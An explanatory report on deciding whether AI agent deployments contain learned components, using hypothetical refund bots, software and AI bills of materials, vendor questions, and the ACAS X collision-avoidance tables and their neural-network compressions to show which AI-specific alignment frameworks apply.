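# Which AI agent deployments contain no learned component, and which alignment frameworks stop applying to them

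## What is being decided, and the terms it needs

In ordinary business use, an AI agent is software that does a job for someone without a person directing every step, such as answering a customer, processing an invoice or booking a delivery slot. Companies use the name for very different programs. Some run a large language model, which is a network that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes its output piece by piece. Others follow rules that staff wrote years before the program was called an agent. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers have published guidance on keeping AI systems to their intended purpose, most of it with trained models in mind. When a team runs a bot that its vendor calls an AI agent, somebody has to decide whether the AI-specific requirements apply to it.

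A vendor's use of the word "agent" is little evidence of whether a product contains a learned component. Gartner (2025), a research and consulting firm, complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand an existing chatbot, AI assistant or robotic process automation tool (software that works through screens and forms by fixed rules) as an agent. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real, but it gave no method, so the figure is best read as an impression. A year later, Gartner (2026) made the same complaint about supply chain planning software. Both complaints are about how capable the products are, and a chatbot that falls short of Gartner's standard can still contain a trained model.

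In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) warn that applying identical standards to very different agents creates either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. They suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. That seems right for a bot that sorts email, but less so for one that can send payments, since a fixed workflow can lose a lot of money before anyone checks it.

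### The terms

Here, an *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal without a person directing each step. For software, sensing can be as simple as reading a web form, and acting as simple as sending a payment instruction. This definition does not require learning. Neither does the one in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, the oldest of the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect. Some newer definitions, such as the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), require at least one AI model.

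A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour came from fitting it to data or feedback, rather than from a person writing that behaviour out. In a neural network, the fitted part is a large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights against examples. A learned component can be as small as a single threshold, if a calculation over past data picked it. A *written rule*, by contrast, is an instruction that a person stated explicitly, such as "refund claims under £50".

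People use the phrase "AI model" too loosely for it to settle whether a bot contains a learned component. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition. One influential wording they quote, from the OECD in 2019, allows a model to be based on data, expert knowledge, or both, so a file of hand-written rules could count as a model.

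A *planner* is a program that searches at run time for actions that reach a goal a person has written down. In route-finding software, for example, a person supplies the map, the destination and the length or travel time of each road, and the program works out the turns. No one writes the route in advance, but no part of the program has to come from training. The word can be confusing because writers on AI agents mostly use "planning" to mean a trained language model producing a list of steps.

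*Alignment* means making a system pursue what its designers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the word for the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Bengio and colleagues use it for a property that a model or system can have to varying degrees. In either sense, the aim also applies to a plain script, since a shop wants its script to do what the shop intended. However, some texts and techniques are specific to AI. An *AI-specific alignment framework* is any policy, standard or set of methods written to keep AI systems, usually trained models, acting as intended.

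### Why "deterministic" does not mean "not learned"

A system is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. People often use the word to mean "just rules". *Agentic Software* (2026), for instance, defines traditional software by its deterministic decision rules, all of which engineers write before the system receives any input. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes software that follows predefined rules from agents that learn from context and adapt. These descriptions fit a lot of software, but they fail as a test for learning. They conflate whether the output repeats with whether engineers wrote the behaviour or the system learned it, and all four combinations exist.

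| | People wrote the behaviour | Fitting to data set the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same input and state, same output | A hand-written script | A trained network with fixed weights and no sampling (in principle) |
| Output varies by chance | A Monte Carlo simulation | A language model that samples its output |

A Monte Carlo simulation shows that randomness doesn't imply learning. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a shop might pay out in refunds in January. She writes down the odds that an order is returned and the range of likely prices, has the computer use random draws to simulate January ten thousand times, and looks at the spread of the results. Two runs give slightly different answers, but she supplied every assumption in both.

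The trained network, by contrast, is a long, fixed calculation once training ends and its owner freezes the weights. It gives the same photograph the same score every time, although nobody wrote down what damage looks like.

For language models, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a formula that pulls the two properties apart. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder then picks one. With the random number generator's state held fixed, the output of an agent at round *r* is

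Y_r = D_λ( P_θ(· | S_r), R_r )

S_r is the agent's state: the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. P_θ stands for the probabilities the model computes from that state using its parameters θ. D_λ is the decoder with its settings λ, and R_r is the state of the pseudo-random number generator. The agent's software then parses Y_r into an action, such as issuing a refund.

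θ contains what the model learned in training, while R_r is the source of randomness. If an engineer fixes R_r along with the weights, context, decoder and numerical environment, the step becomes a repeatable function. Hydari and Iqbal note that a Monte Carlo run with a fixed seed is reproducible in the same way. Fixing the seed doesn't change θ, so an agent that a vendor truthfully calls "deterministic" may still have a learned component, because the vendor may only have fixed a seed or switched sampling off.

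Engineers usually switch sampling off by setting the temperature, a decoder setting, to zero, so that the decoder always takes the likeliest token. The table includes the words "in principle" because this makes the output deterministic in theory, but commercial language model services still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A busy server handles many requests as one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the decoder picks, and the rest of the text builds on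 that choice. Engineers can remove the effect with specially written numerical routines, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that these are noticeably slower.

A plain script can also give different replies to the same message, because its replies can depend on outside systems. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, changing webpages and timeouts among the sources of variation that a random seed doesn't control. A script that refuses a refund on Monday may grant it on Tuesday because the courier has updated the order record. Comparing a bot's replies to ten identical messages therefore gives only weak evidence about whether it contains a learned component.

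### Four refund bots

To illustrate the distinctions, suppose an online shop wants software to handle refund claims, and a vendor offers four versions, all called "AI refund agent".

- **Bot A** uses only rules typed by staff. It reads the claim form, looks up the order and checks that the parcel arrived within the last 30 days and that the claim is under £50. If both hold, it sends the payment instruction. Otherwise it passes the claim to a person.
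- **Bot B** runs the same code with one number changed. Instead of choosing £50, the shop ran a calculation over two years of past claims to find the limit that best separated genuine claims from fraudulent ones, and the answer was £63.
- **Bot C** adds a trained classifier that reads the customer's photographs of damaged goods. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and a written rule tells the bot to pay only if the score is above 0.8.
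- **Bot D** lets a language model choose the steps. The model reads the customer's message and decides whether to ask a question, look up the order, hand over to a person or call the payment tool.

By the definition above, Bot A has no learned component and Bot B has one, the figure 63. In the code, that constant looks exactly like A's, so a reader would have to ask how the shop arrived at it. One fitted number may not deserve the same treatment as a neural network, but the team can consider how much the learning matters once it knows that B has a learned component.

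A is entirely written, while B, C and D each contain a learned component. If the classifier in C runs with fixed weights and D samples its output, only D is random. A team that sorted the bots by whether they give repeatable answers would then group B and C with A and miss their learned components.

Ranking the systems by autonomy gives yet another order. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places automation on a continuum according to how much of a task's "what" and "how" the system decides at run time, and how much its designers decided beforehand. A and B are at the fixed end, and D is well towards the other. A planner that searched for its own sequence of refund steps would also be some way towards D, despite having no learned component.

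B and C are *mixed deployments*, in which written rules and at least one learned component both affect the outcome. D is also one if the shop puts a written cap on the payment tool. Mixed deployments seem to be the norm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most enterprise agentic implementations as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy.

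### Two ways of being outside a framework

Some frameworks leave systems out in their own text. IMDA focuses its guidance on agents built on generative AI models, and notes that other agents decide by deterministic rules or with other kinds of neural network. This focus doesn't exempt anyone from any law, but a shop would reasonably conclude that the guidance is about bot D and not about A, B or C, even though C contains a neural network. Casper and colleagues likewise limit their agenda to general-purpose AI and exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which do have learned components.

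In other cases, the system lacks the component that the framework's methods change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method for language models, people rate a model's outputs, and training uses the ratings as a reward signal to adjust the model's weights. Bot A has no weights to adjust. Staff could rate its refunds, but its behavior would change only if someone rewrote a rule, which is ordinary software maintenance.

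A framework's text can cover an agent even when its methods can't be applied to that agent, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the shop's head office requires every product sold as an AI agent to have a record of safety fine-tuning, meaning extra training that makes a model safer. The policy covers bot A, but nobody can comply because bot A has no weights to train. IMDA's guidance doesn't cover bot A, yet several of the controls it recommends (access limits, human approval, logging) would work on it. A team that writes "out of scope" in its records should therefore also write down whether the text excludes the agent or the method can't be applied to it. IMDA calls its framework a living document, and a later version could add rule-based agents in one sentence, but no change to a policy's wording would make fine-tuning possible on bot A.

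A deployment that is outside in either way may be safe or unsafe. Under bot A's rules, a customer with a £120 coat can file three £40 claims and collect the full amount without a person reviewing them. The bot follows its rule exactly as written, but the rule doesn't match what the shop wanted, which is a *specification error*. Bengio and colleagues list a related error, goal misspecification, among the ways AI development fails, but people were making specification errors in hand-written rules long before systems were trained.

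### The order of work

The team's decision breaks down into seven steps, and the order matters.

1. List the parts of the deployed system, including any outside service it calls. Bot C's classifier might run on another company's servers and show up in the shop's own code as a single line.
2. Test each part for learning, by asking where its behaviour came from. Bot B shows why the code alone may not be enough.
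3. Classify the whole as written rules only, learned, or mixed.
4. Ask whether the system is an agent. This comes after the learning question because people disagree about agency far more than they disagree about whether a number came from a dataset.
5. Read the definitions in the law, standard or policy at hand, with the facts from the earlier steps to compare them against.
6. See which of the framework's methods have something to act on.
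7. Find out what else governs the system, such as rules on *automated decisions*, meaning decisions about a person that software makes wholly or largely, with or without AI.

If a team stopped reviewing bot A at step 3 because it found nothing learned, it would not yet have read any definitions or asked which rules cover software that pays out the shop's money and turns customers down.

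## Listing what the deployed system contains

The team needs a list of the system's parts before it can check whether any of them is learned. The product description is a poor source for this list because some vendors sell old automation as AI agents, and a lot of ordinary office software contains trained models that its users don't know about.

### What labels are worth

Gartner quantifies the first problem by estimating that about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real. The only survey in its press release is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI, which can't support a claim about vendors. Gartner also doesn't say how many thousands of vendors it means, and 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 but 2.6% of 5,000. It has a commercial interest too, since the release promotes a report for its clients on choosing the right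 uses for agents. A buyer therefore can't use the estimate to calculate odds about a particular bot.

The evidence for the opposite error is also based on impressions. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government meeting about software supply chains, records the participants' view that companies are deploying models everywhere and that many users of the products don't know it.

In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies to count AI embedded in other systems, including AI that a third party built or bought for them. It also lists 20 everyday uses that agencies may report collectively, among them sorting incoming email, prioritising help-desk tickets, planning travel routes and unlocking a phone by face. Few office workers would think of their ticket queue as AI. When an agency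 is unsure whether to report something, OMB tells it to err on the side of inclusion.

That instruction should reduce the number of systems that agencies miss, but it should also lead them to list some that don't belong. An entry in a federal inventory is therefore only weak evidence that a system has a learned component. A route planner, for example, can work without any training. The details of an entry can be more useful, since OMB's form asks agencies to describe any data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the models, although they don't have to answer every question for every system. A missing entry is also only weak evidence that a system has no learned component, because the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't file these inventories, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic research.

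OMB's rule of thumb still works well for the shop with the refund bots. The team lists any part that might be learned, notes the uncertainty, and resolves it later.

### Following a claim through the system

Suppose a vendor built bot C, the one with the photograph classifier, and the shop configured it. The team starts with the bot's actions, because people who start from the claim form tend to follow a claim that goes smoothly and stop once it is paid. Bot C can pay, write to the customer or pass the claim to a person. For each action, an engineer finds every line of code that can trigger it and traces it back to the inputs, noting each part.

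The payment path matches the vendor's brochure. The written checks come first, and the photographs then go to the classifier, which an image-recognition company runs on its own servers.

The brochure leaves out a fallback classifier in the error handling. When the image company's service doesn't respond within five seconds, the code loads this older classifier from the vendor's own disk and uses its score instead. This happens on perhaps one claim in a thousand, and on those claims that score determines whether the bot pays.

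Other parts run after the bot has finished. Claims sent to a person go into a help-desk program, which puts them in order, and the order affects how long a customer waits. The payment company may run its own fraud check and block a refund that the bot approved.

Some learned components run before the claim arrives. Suppose the customer database has a "risk band" column, and a rule sends high-risk customers to a person. Another department might fill that column using a model it runs overnight. Even a bot as simple as A would then depend on a learned component, though its own code would show no sign of it. The engineer should ask who or what fills every field that the rules read.

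Bot D needs a slightly different trace because its language model picks the next step at run time. The team lists every tool the model can call and follows each one to its effects. New tools can be added without changing the bot's main program. According to the website of the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, 12 of the 13 enterprise agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting outside tools to an agent.

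For each part on the list, the team should record who made it, who runs it and who can change it, because one supplier's name is often not enough. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement for HubSpot's Breeze agents. A business fills in prompt templates, HubSpot's platform selects the model automatically, and OpenAI supplies the model. According to the paper, neither HubSpot nor the business fully sees what the other contributes.

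### Searching the code

The trace depends on an engineer reading carefully, so a mechanical search is a useful check on it.

She can first look for model files, which often have endings such as .onnx, .safetensors, .pt or .pkl. In bot C, this search would find the old classifier even if she had skipped the error handler. Next, she looks for machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn and XGBoost among the bot's direct and indirect dependencies. Finally, she looks for calls to remote services. Some are easy to spot because they use a model company's software package, but others are ordinary web requests, so she has to check what service runs at every outside address the bot contacts.

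Automated tools can help, but their results depend on what they examine. *TAIBOM* (2025), a paper on inventories for AI systems, describes tools that analyse compiled programs, tools that read package metadata and build files, and tools that inspect source code. A tool that reads only package metadata will find a library an engineer declared but miss a function she pasted in from another project.

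A search hit needs checking, because an engineer may have installed scikit-learn for an experiment and never removed it, and a .pkl file can hold any Python object, such as a table of postcodes. The search can also miss a learned component. A small fitted model can be six numbers in a formula, and the £63 limit in bot B is one number in a settings file.

Often the customer can't run the search. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents they studied were fully closed source at the product level. A customer who buys one of these has to rely on the supplier's documentation.

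### What a bill of materials records

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a nested inventory of a program's components. Bot C's might list the refund program, an image-handling library inside it, and a compression library inside that. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries set out what an SBOM should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces a list from 2021. An SBOM should give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and relationship to the other components. Software can read an SBOM, so a company can check thousands of components against a list of known security flaws. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements, so a vendor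 that sells in Europe may already have one to share.

SBOMs were developed for security and licensing, and an ordinary one can omit a learned component. CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and a file of weights is arguably data. The SBOM could then list the library that runs the old classifier without listing the classifier. Bot B's £63 would not appear under any interpretation, because CISA counts a supplier's own work as a component only if it is an independent, trackable unit of software.

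CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two formats in wide use, and both can now record models. In CycloneDX, whoever writes the SBOM gives a component the type "machine-learning-model" and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* uses a fictional text-to-speech model as its worked example. The model's card gives the training approach (supervised, meaning from labelled examples), the architecture, the dataset and an error rate of 3.2%. The entry also names the older model that this one derives from. The team could answer most of its questions about bot C's classifier from a card like this.

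However, the CycloneDX 1.7 schema, as reproduced in the documentation of the software library SBoM, allows a model card only if the author chose the right component type. If the vendor entered the old classifier as an ordinary file, a search for model cards would miss it.

SPDX took a similar approach. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with more than 90 contributors added an AI profile and a dataset profile to SPDX 3.0. The AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required. Two fields relate directly to learning. The *informationAboutTraining* field takes free text about the training data and algorithms, and the *hyperparameter* field holds settings that developers fixed before training, such as the learning rate. An entry with a learning rate is good evidence of training. A label marking the file as conforming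 to the profile is much less informative, because the two conformance conditions in SPDX's *AI* specification both concern licences.

The newest guidance comes closer to what the team needs. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. For each model, they cover the producer, the version, the lineage and how the producer arrived at the weights. For the whole system, they cover data flow between components, with the interfaces of external services it uses as one example.

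Even a vendor that follows this guidance can list only what it knows. Bot C's vendor sees photographs going out to the image company and a number between 0 and 1 coming back. It can list that interface, but it can list the model behind it only if the image company describes the model. The image company can also replace the model without changing anything in bot C.

Automatic generation doesn't solve this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source generator to produce AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required fields, as expected, because those fields mostly identify the model and the generator starts from the model's identifier. Information about limitations, responsible use and environmental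 impact was sparse or missing. The refund team has a more basic problem, which is that the generator needs a Hugging Face identifier as input, so it can only document a model that someone has already found.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report a similar limit at a large multinational software company, where web scraping and external interfaces could fill 40% of the fields for third-party models. The working group also postponed fields for configuration and deployment to SPDX 3.1 because the information was hard to capture. The omission matters here because a team would want to see a setting such as "use the old classifier after five seconds".

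The team should ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), because one that lists a model is useful evidence that the system contains a learned component. The system may still contain one even if the SBOM lists no model.

### Questions for the vendor

"Does your product use AI?" is a bad question. The vendor can answer yes because of a chatbot in another part of the product, or no because its engineers don't think of a small classifier as AI. Questions about particular parts and where their behaviour came from are harder to answer vaguely. OMB's question about training data is a good one to borrow, and the G7 elements suggest others. For bot C, the shop could send these in writing:

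1. Which outside services does the product contact while it handles a claim, including when something fails, and which company runs each one?
2. For every score, ranking, limit or cut-off that affects a claim, who or what set it, and did anyone use past data to do so?
3. What data did you or your suppliers use to train, fine-tune or evaluate any part of the product?
4. Which version of each model is running today, and who can change it without telling us?
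5. Are there features that use a model and are switched off now but could come on through a setting or an update?
6. Which of these answers did you confirm with your own suppliers, and which details are you withholding?

The second question would catch bot B. The fifth matters because the model can depend on configuration. Staufer and colleagues found nine agents that explicitly let users choose among models from different providers.

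The shop may not get good answers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their index four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments. The researchers' search of public material had not found 227 of the 1,350 pieces of information they were looking for. The index covers widely used, highly autonomous products, so a small refund vendor might be either more or less forthcoming. A customer has leverage that academics lack, especially before signing the contract.

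### What testing from outside can show

Tests are most useful for showing that something learned is present. For example, a customer might write that her teapot "arrived as a jigsaw". If the bot apologizes for the breakage and asks for a photograph, a keyword script probably didn't produce the reply, since its author would have had to anticipate the word "jigsaw". The reply more likely came from a language model or a person.

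Tests can also find a rule without showing where it came from. A tester could work out that bot B's limit is about £63 by sending in claims for £60, £62 and £64. The odd figure might make her suspicious, but a manager could have picked it.

Repeating the same input is the weakest of these tests, because a trained classifier with fixed weights, like bot C's, also gives the same output each time. Bot D samples its replies, but it can look repeatable too, because its software might store answers and resend them when a question recurs. Even without storage, a few repeats may not reveal the sampling. If the model gives its most common reply 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts all produce that reply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

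Testing can also miss rarely used paths. Suppose the old classifier handles one claim in a thousand, at random. A tester who sends 200 ordinary claims has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never reaching it. She would need roughly 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Causing the failure on purpose is much quicker. On a test copy of bot C, an engineer can block the connection to the image company, send one claim and see what the bot does. She can also log every outside address that the copy contacts, which would reveal a remote service she had missed in the code, but not what runs behind it.

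Asking a bot what it is won't help much, because a script with no learned component can also print "I'm an AI assistant." AI use may also go undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing it by default for 21 of their 30 agents, and six agents explicitly used browser-like identification that made their web traffic look like a person's.

### The component list for bot C

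The team won't be able to inspect some parts, and the list should show which ones and why. CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. The same distinction works well here, because an empty cell could mean either, or that the team forgot to ask. "Unknown" means that nobody the team asked could answer, so someone may need to ask further up the supply chain. "Withheld" means that a supplier has the answer and won't share it, which is an issue to address through the contract.

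The team should also date the list and name the person who updates it, because several of bot C's parts can change without the shop doing anything. The origin column in the list below contains only what the team has read or a supplier has stated in writing.

| Part | Made or run by | Effect on a claim | How the team found it | What the team knows of its origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim form and control code | Vendor | Collects the claim and calls the other parts | Read the code | Vendor's engineers wrote it |
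| Order database | Shop | Supplies the delivery date and price | Traced the inputs | Staff and the courier enter the data; no calculated scores |
| 30-day and £50 limits | Shop | Send older or larger claims to a person | Read the settings | Staff chose both figures |
| Damage classifier | Image company | Scores the photographs from 0 to 1 | Followed a web request; asked the vendor | Image company says it trained the model on labelled photographs; data and current version withheld |
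| 0.8 cut-off | Vendor | Allows payment only above this score | Read the code | Vendor says an engineer chose it without using past data |
| Old damage classifier | Vendor | Replaces the image company's score after five seconds | Found the model file; blocked the connection in a test | Vendor says its staff trained it; training data unknown |
| Payment service and fraud check | Payment company | Sends the refund or blocks it | Followed the payment path; asked the company | Company confirms that a fraud check exists; method withheld |
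| Help-desk queue | Help-desk software company | Orders the claims that wait for a person | Followed the hand-over path | Sorting method unknown; question sent to the supplier |

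## Deciding whether a component is learned

The team now has a list of parts and some notes on where each one came from. For each part, it can ask whether any of the mapping from inputs to actions was fitted to data or feedback.

A formula makes the question more exact. Call the part's behaviour a *policy*, π_θ, which takes an input x, such as a refund claim, and returns an action. θ stands for the values inside the policy that could have been different, such as a limit in pounds or the weights of a network. The part is learned if some procedure chose any of those values like this:

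θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L(π_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a past example, and yᵢ is what people found out about it, such as whether the claim was fraudulent. The loss L measures how bad the policy's action would have been. The procedure searches for the values of θ with the lowest total loss. Learning from feedback is similar, but the procedure searches for the highest reward. A written rule also has a θ, but a person set every value in it.

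### The same £50 twice

A manager typed in bot A's £50 limit. Suppose the shop had set bot B's limit with a rougher calculation than the one that produced £63. An analyst tries three limits on 1,000 past claims whose outcomes the shop knows. The shop loses the amount of each fraudulent claim under the limit, and spends £4 of staff time on every claim above it, fraudulent or not.

| Limit | Fraudulent claims paid | Staff time | Total cost |
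|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £400 | £2,200 | £2,600 |
| £50 | £800 | £1,300 | £2,100 |
| £80 | £2,200 | £700 | £2,900 |

A limit of £50 gives the lowest total, so it becomes B's limit. Both bots now contain the same line of code, which pays a claim if the amount is under 50, but only B's limit is learned.

Although the two programs are identical, how each limit was chosen matters when something goes wrong. B's £50 is a good limit only while new claims resemble the 1,000 old ones. If fraudsters switch to £45 claims, the analyst should rerun the calculation on recent data. A's £50 depends on the manager's judgement, so someone has to ask her what she was trying to achieve.

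The evidence of a component's origin is usually outside the program. It could be an analyst's spreadsheet, a training script in another folder, or a note a programmer left when she changed a number. If no such evidence survives and nobody remembers, the team should record the origin as "unknown".

Managers look at data too. Suppose A's manager read a fraud report before she entered the £50 limit. The team can ask whether different figures in the report would have changed the limit without anyone making a new decision. If she weighed the report against other things, such as the risk of annoying honest customers, the limit is her decision. If she copies whatever figure the spreadsheet recommends, the calculation determines the limit. A manager who nearly always follows the spreadsheet is somewhere in between, and I doubt any definition would settle her case neatly.

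Even one fitted number counts under this test. An average is the number that minimises the sum of squared errors, so a script that contains last year's average delivery time contains a fitted value. The team should answer "yes, one average" rather than reinterpret the test to get a "no".

### A table that engineers calculated

Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful case because engineers have built systems that do it with written rules, with a calculated table and with neural networks.

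The rule-based system is TCAS, which large airliners must carry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how it works. TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and compares the time and distance of their closest approach with thresholds. If they would pass too close, it projects a climb and a descent, picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, and advises the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. Many more if-then rules handle exceptions. Changing one of these rules can affect safety and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also produced more and more nuisance alerts as air traffic grew.

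Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table that gives the cost of each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The system looks up the current situation and advises the cheapest manoeuvre. Nobody typed in those costs. Engineers described an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of situations, a list of manoeuvres, the probability that a manoeuvre leads from one situation to another, and a cost for each thing that can happen. A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

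Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · min_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the table's entry for manoeuvre a in situation s. C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching situation s′, and the last term is the cost of the best manoeuvre from there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert. One second before the aircraft meet, doing nothing leads to a collision with probability 1%, so its expected penalty is 100. Climbing reduces the probability to 0.1%, so its expected penalty is 20, which is 10 for the alert plus 10 for the remaining risk. The program enters 100 and 20 in the table, and the system advises a climb because its entry is lower. The program then uses the 20 to calculate entries for the situations one second earlier.

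Calculating the table is optimisation rather than learning, because it uses no past examples and every entry follows from the input probabilities and costs. For ACAS X, engineers assumed that the other aircraft's acceleration varies randomly around zero and that the pilot's delay follows a standard distribution. If people chose all the probabilities and costs, the table contains nothing learned.

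However, the engineers also tuned the system. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months in which the developers repeatedly simulated encounters, measured the results and adapted the logic, either by hand or with an automated optimiser. Developers of such systems draw simulated encounters from statistical models. Before ACAS X, researchers had updated those models by fitting them to nine months of radar tracks from across much of the continental United States. A cost is therefore learned if the optimiser set it using results from such simulations, but not if an engineer read the results and chose a new cost.

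The test for a learned component counts only values that a procedure picked. Most bug fixes are decisions by a programmer, so software is not learned just because people tested and adjusted it. For ACAS X, a fair entry in the component list would be "table calculated from a written model, with some costs possibly fitted". The team would need the tuning records to be more definite.

### The same table as a neural network

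The full horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, needs hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to just over 2 GB by dropping situations in areas where the scores changed smoothly, but certified avionics still couldn't hold it. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough, and trained a neural network that needs 2.4 MB.

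The training matches the formula for learning closely. Each example is one of the reduced table's 120 million situations, and the correct answer is the table's five scores for that situation, one for each piece of advice (here, higher scores are better). The loss is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ_a w_a · (Q_θ(s, a) − Q(s, a))²

The weight w_a is larger when the network scores the best advice too low or any other advice too high, because those errors can change which advice scores highest. With these weights, the network reproduced the table's turning advice 90–94% of the time, compared with only 72–74% with an ordinary squared error.

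The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks. Together, these are about the same size as the original network and run slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had about 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, but reversed their advice somewhat more often.

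Training set these networks' weights and introduced behaviour that no engineer chose, although arguably the networks didn't learn anything about flying, since every example came from a table that engineers had already calculated. The single large network gave different advice from the table in about 2% of situations. Some of the differences are improvements, because the network's output varies smoothly where the table jumps from one listed situation to the next. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near miss.

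Testing the table therefore isn't enough to establish that the networks are safe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) shows how to prove statements about every input in a range. Each node in these networks outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Once a solver knows which nodes are at zero, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations. Each network has 300 such nodes, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. The Reluplex solver avoids most of them by considering a node's two cases separately only when it can't make progress otherwise.

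The solver checked ten properties, each on some or all of the 45 networks. It proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Another property, about distant and much slower intruders, held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. One network was supposed to output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after a "weak left" advisory when the vertical separation was large. The solver found an input for which it did neither, and its output differed from the table's. The developers planned to retrain that network.

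These proofs cover one advisory at a time, but an aircraft follows a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether a series of advisories could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed, and still found encounters that ended in a collision, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They tested networks from an early prototype, so their result doesn't show that the table in today's standards is unsafe.

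*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the small networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of the situations where it reports no conflict, but in only 57–70% of those where it advises a turn. The 57–70% figure is far worse than the 90–94% in the 2018 study, though some of the gap may arise because the earlier figure is for the single large network and the tables have different sizes. Still, a high average accuracy is clearly poor evidence here, because most situations need no action and the networks usually get those right.

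Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without any training. They rewrote each one as a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart of yes/no questions about the input, with repeated sections merged. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams give the same advice as the tables in every listed situation. But the diagrams leave out the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once.

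An exact copy like this is as learned as the original. It also let Boniol and colleagues check the ten properties on the tables themselves. The tables satisfy the "weak left" property that the network had broken, but violate several others, including some that the Reluplex solver had proved for particular networks. A proof about either a learned copy or its original doesn't automatically apply to the other.

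A third group keeps the network and corrects it. In a *Safety Net*, a small table stores the right answer for every listed situation that the network gets wrong, and the program checks this table first. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the data right, and the combined systems matched the original tables in every listed situation, but a match isn't guaranteed for situations between the listed ones.

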